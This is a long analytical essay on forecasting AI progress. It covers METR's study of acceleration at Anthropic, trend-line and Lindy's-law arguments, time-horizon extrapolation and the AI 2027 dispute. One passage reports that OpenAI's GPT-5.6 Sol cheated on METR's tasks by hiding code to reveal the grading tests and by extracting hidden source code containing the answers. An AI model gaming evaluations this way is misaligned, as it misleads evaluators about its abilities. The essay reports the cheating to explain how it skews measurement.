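A separate dispute concerns a possible second speed-up, in late 2025. It began with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's previous trend. Anthropic published slopes for more than one breakpoint:

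| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows use the same data, and their earlier slopes are almost identical. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the second slope, which in the bottom row depends on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The same thing happened with the invented series, where the ratio rose from 1.7 to 3 as the breakpoint moved towards one unusually high score.

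Mythos Preview may really have been as much better as its score suggests, but one strong model isn't enough to tell whether the pace of progress has changed or progress has jumped once. Todd makes this objection to a recent jump in benchmark results, which he describes as a single data point that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue. Nine days after Mythos Preview, it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

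### METR's study inside Anthropic

By autumn, data on more models was available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes this passage in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

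This is very close to the 1.86 that Anthropic got in April with its earlier breakpoint. The higher estimate fits METR's result poorly. If Anthropic had gained 15.7 points a year until February and 67.4 points a year after that, its average rate over the year to October would have been about 3.2 times the old rate, which is above METR's interval.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The same essay notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read the data wishfully.

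#### Unreleased models

METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times Anthropic had given in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to new unreleased models, for which it had scores. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, and METR knew them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

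The internal models also help show whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. Several models in a row above the old trend are better evidence of a faster pace than Mythos Preview alone was.

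Including unreleased models, however, creates a problem because they have no release date. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and it always releases a model three months after training it. If a chart dates the older models by release but the newest by the end of training, a year's gain appears to take nine months. The rate then appears to be 20 points a year, a third faster than it really is. Any estimate that mixes released and unreleased models has to date them all the same way.

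#### One company or all of them

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across alternative ways of doing the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a speed-up of 1.4 times.

A company can speed up without the field doing so. Suppose the best models improve by 15 points a year and one company has stayed 7 points behind them. If it catches up within a year, it gains 22 points, almost 1.5 times its old rate, while the frontier moves no faster than before. METR considered two other explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

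The first of these would inflate the 1.9 directly, because the earlier scores set the rate that METR compares against. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow for other reasons, which METR lists as a possibility, and that would have a similar effect. If the true earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, a later rate of 29 points would be a speed-up of 1.5 times, not 1.9.

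#### What the index leaves out

The AECI covers tasks that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny. Kinniment and colleagues describe the same difficulty in METR's update on public models two weeks later. In the title, they call capabilities both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

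METR thinks it may instead have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if the index has not kept up with the models' practical effects.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public case for a doubled pace therefore depends mainly on the AECI, although METR based its own confidence partly on the unpublished evidence.

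METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This weakens the idea that Anthropic merely got a temporary jump from a larger training run. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had likewise credited human researchers with the gains behind Mythos Preview. In informal polls, some employees said the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

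The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company seems to have crossed that threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

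### The public frontier barely steepened

Epoch's public index shows a much smaller change. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. Epoch's estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 and 15 points a year, so the frontier sped up by roughly 10%. An error of one or two points in either model's score could erase the difference.

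In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI has reached a higher level but that its rate of improvement hasn't kept rising. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development more and more, would require that rate to keep rising. Epoch's public index supports his argument, since the pace rose in 2024 and then stayed close to its new level for two years.

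Naam had also tried converting Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public scale, with help from a Claude model, and found a less impressive jump. The conversion was imperfect, since at least one other score, Claude 3 Opus's, didn't match Epoch's published figure.

METR's study came out after Naam's article and used models he couldn't have known about, but it contradicts him less than the headline figure suggests. A fit with one breakpoint assumes a constant rate on each side, so a ratio of 1.9 can't show whether the pace is still rising or settled at a new level a year ago. To tell which, METR would need enough models from after October 2025 to detect a second breakpoint, and the newest models would again influence the result most.

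The estimates for the period since late 2025 now run from 1.1 to more than 4:

| Estimate | Models | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's, up to Mythos Preview | 4.28 |
| Anthropic, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's, up to Mythos Preview | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 documentation | Anthropic's, without METR's newest models | 1.7 |
| METR, main estimate | Anthropic's, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
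| METR, wider comparison | All developers' | 1.4 |
| Public ECI, 16 points a year against 14 or 15 | Best released models from any company | About 1.1 |

Anthropic used the same scores for the top two rows, so the gap between them comes entirely from the difference in method. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from adding unreleased models to the data. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 also comes from the choice of models, but that choice changes what is measured from Anthropic's rate of improvement to the industry's.

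The remaining difference, between 1.4 and 1.1, combines several causes. The AECI uses some private benchmarks. METR compares growth before and after October 2025, while the public figure compares two record-setting models with a trend that began in 2024. Separating these causes would require running the same calculation on one index, with and without the unreleased models. Epoch can't do that until Anthropic releases the models or publishes their scores.

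## The argument that straight trend lines continue

Whether the pace of AI progress doubled in late 2025 or barely changed, a forecaster still has to decide how long the current trend will last. One popular answer is to extend the line. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The measure has followed a straight line for years, on some choice of axes.
2. Lines like this usually continue.
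3. Nobody knows of anything that will break this one soon.
4. The best forecast is therefore to extend it.

### From Moore's law to time horizons

The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he predicted ten more years of the same. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, so the trend line changed slope after its first decade. The new slope held for much longer. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years gives 2.4 billion for 2011, when Intel's largest processor had 2.6 billion. Chipmakers planned their research around a shared roadmap based on the law, which may have helped it hold.

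The blogger Scott Alexander turned Moore's law into a more general rule in a 2018 post on Slate Star Codex. He was responding to economists who had found that 18 times as many people worked on transistors as in 1971, but the number of transistors per chip was still growing by about 35% a year. At a conference on the subject, someone objected that progress would have to stall because the supply of researchers can't grow exponentially forever. Alexander replied that "the Gods Of Straight Lines" were stronger than common sense. He pointed out that a million transistors on one chip by 1990 would have sounded absurd in 1970.

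Another of his examples is weaker. He imagines a futurist in ancient Greece who takes the growth of the world economy seriously and correctly predicts a world fifty thousand times richer two thousand years later. That would take average growth of about 0.5% a year, several times the usual estimates for the ancient world. The economy reached that size because growth sped up, so the Greek's straight line would have been far too low. Alexander lists the Industrial Revolution among the events that changed trends, and he says Moore's law seems to be slowing. He claims only that people who say an exponential can't possibly continue have a bad record.

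Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to AI in 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that expecting AI to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He extended two trends, the growth of training compute and the fall in the compute needed for a given result. Each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about three), so together they would multiply "effective compute" by ten each year, or by nearly 100,000 between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027. He thought a similar increase had separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, so he expected another jump in capability of that size, with further gains from giving models tools and letting them reason step by step.

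Both of these lines track inputs. To relate inputs to abilities, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, but there is no scale for checking whether the next jump would be equally large.

In a September 2025 blog post, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extrapolated METR's measured time horizons and predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. His prediction was close to METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would grow to eight hours by August 2026.

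### Straight lines chosen in hindsight

It's easy to find a measure that satisfies the first premise, because any rising series becomes a straight line under some relabelling of its scores. Chart-makers can also usually choose between several measures.

Computer chips provide two trend lines to compare, clock speed and transistor count. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, so clock speed had doubled about every 2.8 years. A forecaster in 2004 could have extended that line to more than 500 gigahertz by 2024. But chips became too hot to run much faster, and the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached about 6 gigahertz, while transistor counts kept growing throughout. People now cite transistor counts as evidence that trend lines continue, but in 2004 clock speed would have looked like an equally good example.

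Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down* (2018), a reply to Alexander, likewise compares the straightness of such charts to hindsight bias. If people choose measures after seeing which ones rose steadily, they will leave out most of the trends that broke.

METR's chart is less open to this charge, because its researchers don't seem to have picked the measure for the shape of its trend. METR researcher Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that she, like Barnes, hadn't expected such a clear exponential. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, another METR researcher, called the trend "extremely robust" over roughly five years.

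A harder test is to fix the scale and the slope, then check whether new models fall on the line. METR's seven-month line fails this test, because the best models since 2024 have landed further and further above it. The first premise is therefore true of time horizons only if the trend consists of two lines with different slopes. The change in slope is itself a case of a straight line that didn't continue, and anyone extending the trend has to specify which of the two lines they mean.

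### Hindcasts of technology costs

Researchers can test the second premise by *hindcasting*, which means making a forecast with only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. If they do this for many technologies, a few famous successes can't dominate the result.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. One was a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

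Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The most elaborate formulas did worse. One that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This supports extending simple lines, at least when the alternative is adding more terms.

The errors were still large. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of 2 either way. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about 5.

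Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how forecast errors grow. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each one, they took the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended it from the latest cost. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

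They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shock is permanent. A fit like METR's instead assumes that each deviation is temporary and that the next model should return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially a short way ahead. In its simplest form, the typical error is:

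error = K · √(τ + τ²/m)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term under the root comes from new shocks piling up. The second comes from having the slope slightly wrong, which matters more the further the line goes. In multiples of *K*, the errors are:

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
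|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using 5 past changes | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Using 16 past changes | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

The real errors grew at about this rate, but their squares were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term to the formula to account for this. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test.

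For solar panels, the improved formula gives a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to more than a dollar, with about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The hindcasts therefore support extending a line as a central forecast, provided the forecaster also gives a range that widens quickly.

Farmer and Lafond's results may make trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is. They chose the 53 technologies by looking at the full record, including the years they then forecast, which excluded any technology whose early progress later reversed. Of the 53 series, 39 are for chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis, which might have broken several trends at once.

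Time horizons have also grown faster than any of the 53 technologies in these data improved. The fastest, DNA sequencing, got about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while time horizons more than tripled each year on METR's original trend. Technologies that improved faster also had bigger yearly shocks, so a trend as fast as METR's might be harder to predict than any of the 53.

#### When the effort behind a trend slows

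Wright's law and Moore's law disagree about what happens if production stops growing so quickly. Suppose cumulative production is *x* and cost is proportional to x^(−w). If *x* grows as e^(gt), then:

cost ∝ e^(−wgt)

Cost falls exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. If *g* halves, the yearly rate of decline also halves under Wright's law but stays the same under Moore's law.

Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so their data could barely distinguish the two laws. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction. These studies show that cost trends tend to continue while the effort behind them keeps growing. They contain little evidence about what happens when that effort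 stops growing, which a forecaster needs to know if compute growth is about to slow.

Alexander's own example raises the same problem. Transistor counts stayed on their trend line while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. He thinks exponentially growing inputs normally produce steady progress, and that this should be the default assumption. If he is right, a trend line should bend down once its inputs stop growing exponentially. His answer to this in 2018 was that AI might eventually do the research.

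### Forecasts of levelling off, and trends that did

Forecasters have also erred by expecting trends to flatten too soon. Alexander gives two examples on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. In countries where birth rates were falling, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at about the same pace. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (which Alexander attributes to a "World Energy Organization") showed additions of solar power levelling off from roughly the year of publication, but solar power kept growing.

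Both examples show that a trend can continue long after experts expect it to bend. They don't show how often that happens, because Alexander picked them for a "hall of fame" of mistaken S-curves and didn't count the correct ones. The energy agency also describes its scenarios as the results of particular policies, not as predictions. The birth rates had to flatten eventually, and Alexander thinks South Korea's may just have done so.

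Alexander's example of a trend that stopped is the airspeed record. It rose for decades as each kind of engine improved to its limit and the next replaced it, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets. The record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. He argues that nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next kind of engine.

AI progress has been similar so far, with reasoning training taking over when gains from larger models seemed to be slowing. Someone in 1960 could have said, correctly, that engineers had always found a new engine in time to keep the airspeed record rising, but the record later stalled. Processor clock speeds stopped rising for a different reason, a physical limit on how much heat a chip can shed. Both industries kept improving other things after these trends stalled.

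### Extending a line or modelling its causes

The third premise, that nothing will break the line soon, is a claim about causes, so a forecaster who extends a line without knowing what drives it cannot support it. Alexander agrees that the best method is to understand the process. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover, and how many are still susceptible.

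For AI, he thinks forecasters understand some of the causes, such as the cost and construction of data centres. They know less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody can fully explain why models improve so regularly with scale.

Aschenbrenner's forecast shows how hard it is to judge whether a known threat will end a trend. He warned that companies were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had used more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but he cited research in which the benefit had almost vanished after 16 repetitions. He wrote that progress would plateau without something new. He was still optimistic, mainly because industry insiders were confident and people learn from far less text than models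 do.

Something new did arrive a few months later, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. That supports extending the line, but nobody could have predicted from the chart why the line would continue, and the next obstacle may not have a solution. Growth in compute will probably slow, which could break the trend, so the third premise is doubtful for forecasts that run much beyond 2028.

A causal model can also forecast worse than a trend line. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Extending a trend can help because past costs already reflect causes that experts forget or underestimate. The two methods work best together, with forecasters starting from the line and using the causal model to judge when to depart from it.

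### Lindy's law

Alexander proposes *Lindy's law* as a default for people who don't trust anyone's model. Under this law, something that has already lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. In his example, a sign gives the time of a geyser's last eruption. If that was 100,000 years ago, you would have to be extraordinarily lucky to arrive within an hour of the next eruption. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely.

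The mathematics assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life. Let *T* be its age and *R* the time it has left. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/(T + R), is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *r* years if that fraction is more than T/(T + r), so:

P(the trend ends within r years) = 1 − T/(T + r) = r/(T + r)

In May 2026 Alexander dated the modern era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it would end within two years was therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The formula gives even odds of lasting another seven years. (He says it would last seven more years "on average", but seven is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long lives.)

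The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts at least 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, when progress sped up | 2 years | 50% | 29% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
| 2012, the start of the deep-learning boom | 14 years | 12.5% | 74% |

A trend line could reasonably start in 2012, 2019 or 2024. Someone asking whether AI in general will keep improving quickly could start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. Someone using METR's data could start in 2019, because the data begin with GPT-2 that year. Someone who wants to extend the recent, faster line should start around 2024, where Epoch AI and *METR Time Horizons* both place the speed-up.

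Alexander's own wording also points to 2024, because he says the best guess for how long a mysterious trend will continue before changing shape is the time since it last changed. By that rule, the fast trend had about an even chance of changing by 2028. If speeding up and slowing down are equally likely, the chance of a slowdown within two years is about 25%.

The result also depends on whether we measure the trend's age in years or doublings. There were about 14.4 doublings between GPT-2's 2 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the next two years would bring 5.6 more, so the formula using doublings gives 5.6/(14.4 + 5.6), or 28%. At the faster rate of one doubling every 89 days, it gives 36%. Lindy's law has no rule for choosing between years and doublings, and the two give the same answer only if the pace has never changed.

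The assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment is also questionable, since people tend to study and argue about a trend when it looks striking. Lindy's law is still useful against someone who is sure the trend is about to end but can't say why. Its probabilities depend too much on the start date to be useful for much else.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Expert forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, well above the top of their range, and machine-learning researchers had been even more pessimistic than the forecasters.

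The same case also counts against extending lines. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, warned that making models larger would be an impractical way to solve it "if scaling trends continue". That prediction extended a trend in model size, and it was wrong because size wasn't the only thing that changed. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer from many attempts.

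*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports similar errors. Both AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a test of reading comprehension. All three are scored as percentages, and the scores rose quickly in the middle of their range, which makes them hard to predict for anyone who expects steady gains. The errors are therefore weaker evidence of how forecasters would do on other measures.

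Trend-based forecasts have done better on the whole, but they have also tended to be too low. METR's original trend line was far below Claude Opus 4.6's result, and Ord's forecast greatly underestimated how fast costs would fall on ARC-AGI-1. Schrittwieser's prediction that models would be able to work for a full eight-hour day came true about five months early, if a 50% success rate on METR's tasks of that length counts. Situational Awareness correctly predicted that models would soon overtake human experts on GPQA, where Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% in 2024 and people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. Its main prediction, for 2027, isn't due yet.

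These forecasts all come from a period when progress sped up, so any straight line drawn from earlier data would be too low. Experts who expected a slowdown therefore look worse than those who extended the line, however good their reasoning was. In a period of slowing progress, the ranking could be reversed.

The institute's more recent survey offers a cleaner comparison because its questions are about time horizons. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public for METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours.

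| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings. The institute ran the survey in April and May, about eight months before the end of the year, so the experts' median implies a doubling time of roughly seven months. This matches METR's original trend rather than the faster one since 2024.

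Their second answer implies a much sharper slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, and if that happens during 2030, each doubling takes about two and a half to three years. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027. The curve through the experts' medians therefore follows the old line until the end of 2026 and then bends sharply, much like the projections for solar power. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps few individual experts hold both views.

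In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guesses that AI time horizons on METR's kind of software task will exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, at the usual 50% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April. Growing from 16 hours to 100 by the end of December would take 2.6 doublings, or one every 100 days or so, which is close to METR's trend since 2024. But the employee doubts that METR can make enough long tasks to measure such horizons, and wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to lose its meaning at several weeks of work. A team can split up a month-long project in a way that it can't split up an hour of debugging, so the number of hours may no longer indicate how hard the work is for one person.

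## From a trend line to a forecast date

Turning METR's chart into a date takes four inputs: the current time horizon, the doubling time, the target horizon, and the shape of the curve between them. If the doubling time *d* stays constant, the wait is:

wait = d · log₂(target / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the target horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. The table uses METR's January 2026 doubling times for fits that start in 2024, 2023 and 2019.

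| Doubling time | Wait for a work-month | Date | Wait for a work-year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 300 days | February 2027 | 617 days | December 2027 |
| 130.8 days | 443 days | June 2027 | 911 days | October 2028 |
| 196.5 days | 665 days | February 2028 | 1,369 days | January 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the forecast date for the work-month by one year and for the work-year by two, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with the distance to the target. An error in the starting value shifts every date on a line by the same amount. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, each date in the table should be one doubling time earlier.

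The targets are measured in working hours. Reading "a month" as 730 calendar hours adds 2.1 doublings to the forecast, or about six months even at the fastest rate.

### An uncertain starting value

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from the same runs, depending on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The last column assumes a doubling time of four months.

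| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Wait for a work-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 16 months |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Already over |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress. Discarding the attempts gives such a wide interval because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

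METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't then use that model as evidence that the trend has continued.

METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours also affects the first table. Mythos Preview's figure is a lower bound, so the table's dates are too late if the model was much better than the suite could measure. METR's March 2026 correction has a small effect by comparison. A 20% cut in the horizon is 0.32 doublings, which delays a forecast by 29 days at the fastest rate and 63 days at the slowest. The correction also flattens the trend slightly. If it grew steadily from zero in early 2024 to 20% two years later, the 88.6-day doubling time would lengthen to about 92 days.

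METR's November 2026 update provides a newer starting value. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the trend continues from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach month-long work tasks in April 2027 and year-long ones in May 2028.

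Extrapolating from Mythos Preview's 16 hours at the same rate also gives two months, because that line reaches 41 hours when Astra comes out. The agreement is reassuring, although "about a work week" is a rough figure and 16 hours was only a minimum.

### When each doubling takes less time

All of these dates assume an exponential. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes *d* days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Then *n* doublings take:

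wait = 10d · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10*d* days. Starting again from 16 hours in April 2026:

| First doubling | Work-month | Work-year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 266 days, not 300 | 461 days, not 617 | 886 days (September 2028) |
| 196.5 days | 589 days, not 665 | 1,022 days, not 1,369 | 1,965 days (August 2031) |

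The bend barely changes the forecast date for a work-month horizon, but it has a very large effect on the dates for much longer horizons. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite also depends on exactly how fast the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, that date is 20*d* away, and if each takes 20% less, it is only 5*d* away. Past horizons contain almost no information about that date, as the forum analysis of METR's data found.

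#### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast to use such a curve. Co-author Eli Lifland originally gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow superexponentially, not counting any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

The paper argued that later doublings might be easier, since going from one-month projects to two-month projects may take fewer new skills than going from one day to two. It also argued that no exponential ever reaches the infinite horizon of an AI that matches human experts on tasks of any length. The second argument is correct, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. Horizons could grow exponentially for another ten years before the curve bends upward.

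*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, attacks the forecast's mathematics at length. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve and how little justification it has. The writer of this second post had also distrusted the curve, and had set its probability to about zero when trying out the forecast's code.

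The formula for the infinite horizon contains *d* but not the current horizon. At the faster rate, infinity is therefore 886 days away whether today's models can manage 16 hours or 16 minutes. On an exponential, starting 60 times lower would delay every target by 523 days. It's hard to trust a forecast of very capable AI that barely depends on how capable AI is now.

The authors replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, which they would mostly fix, and they paid a $500 bounty. They denied that the critique overturned their main conclusion. They also defended publishing an imperfect model, because it shows where their dates come from and gives others something to criticise and improve.

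Early results seemed to favour the critics. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the superexponential line on AI 2027's chart reached 4 hours by the end of that year, and didn't expect any model to get there in time. None did, as far as METR's published measurements show, but Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in April 2026, only about three months late. Part of that rise is probably due to METR's switch to a larger task suite.

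The longer record also seems more consistent with the curve than it did in 2025. The table compares two curves that both pass through GPT-2's 2 seconds and Mythos Preview's 16 hours.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 1.7 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Measured | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |

The superexponential curve comes closer both times, and it becomes infinite in early 2028. But a line that bent once in 2024 would also pass near these points, and it would never become infinite. So the speed-up is evidence against a single exponential since 2019, but it doesn't support the prediction that each future doubling will be quicker than the last.

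#### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The group has revised its dates several times. According to 一色's column on a Japanese technology site, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the group's December 2025 model forecast an AI that can do software development almost entirely by itself for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034. Those dates were about four years later than before, partly because the new model included limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

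The authors then graded their original scenario in February 2026. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as they had predicted, and that they now expected artificial general intelligence between 2029 and 2032. A slower pace delays distant events most. At two-thirds speed, a milestone that the scenario placed 32 months after publication, in December 2027, would take 48 months and arrive in April 2029.

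In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction but, unlike the group, thinks an AI that fully automates AI research is less than 50% likely in 2027. He also asks why people needed METR's report to change their minds, and whether their forecasts really depend on the exact points on the AECI chart. They probably do, because small changes in the assumed acceleration move these dates by years. A forecaster who fits such a curve will have to revise often, even when nothing dramatic happens.

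### Reliability as part of the target

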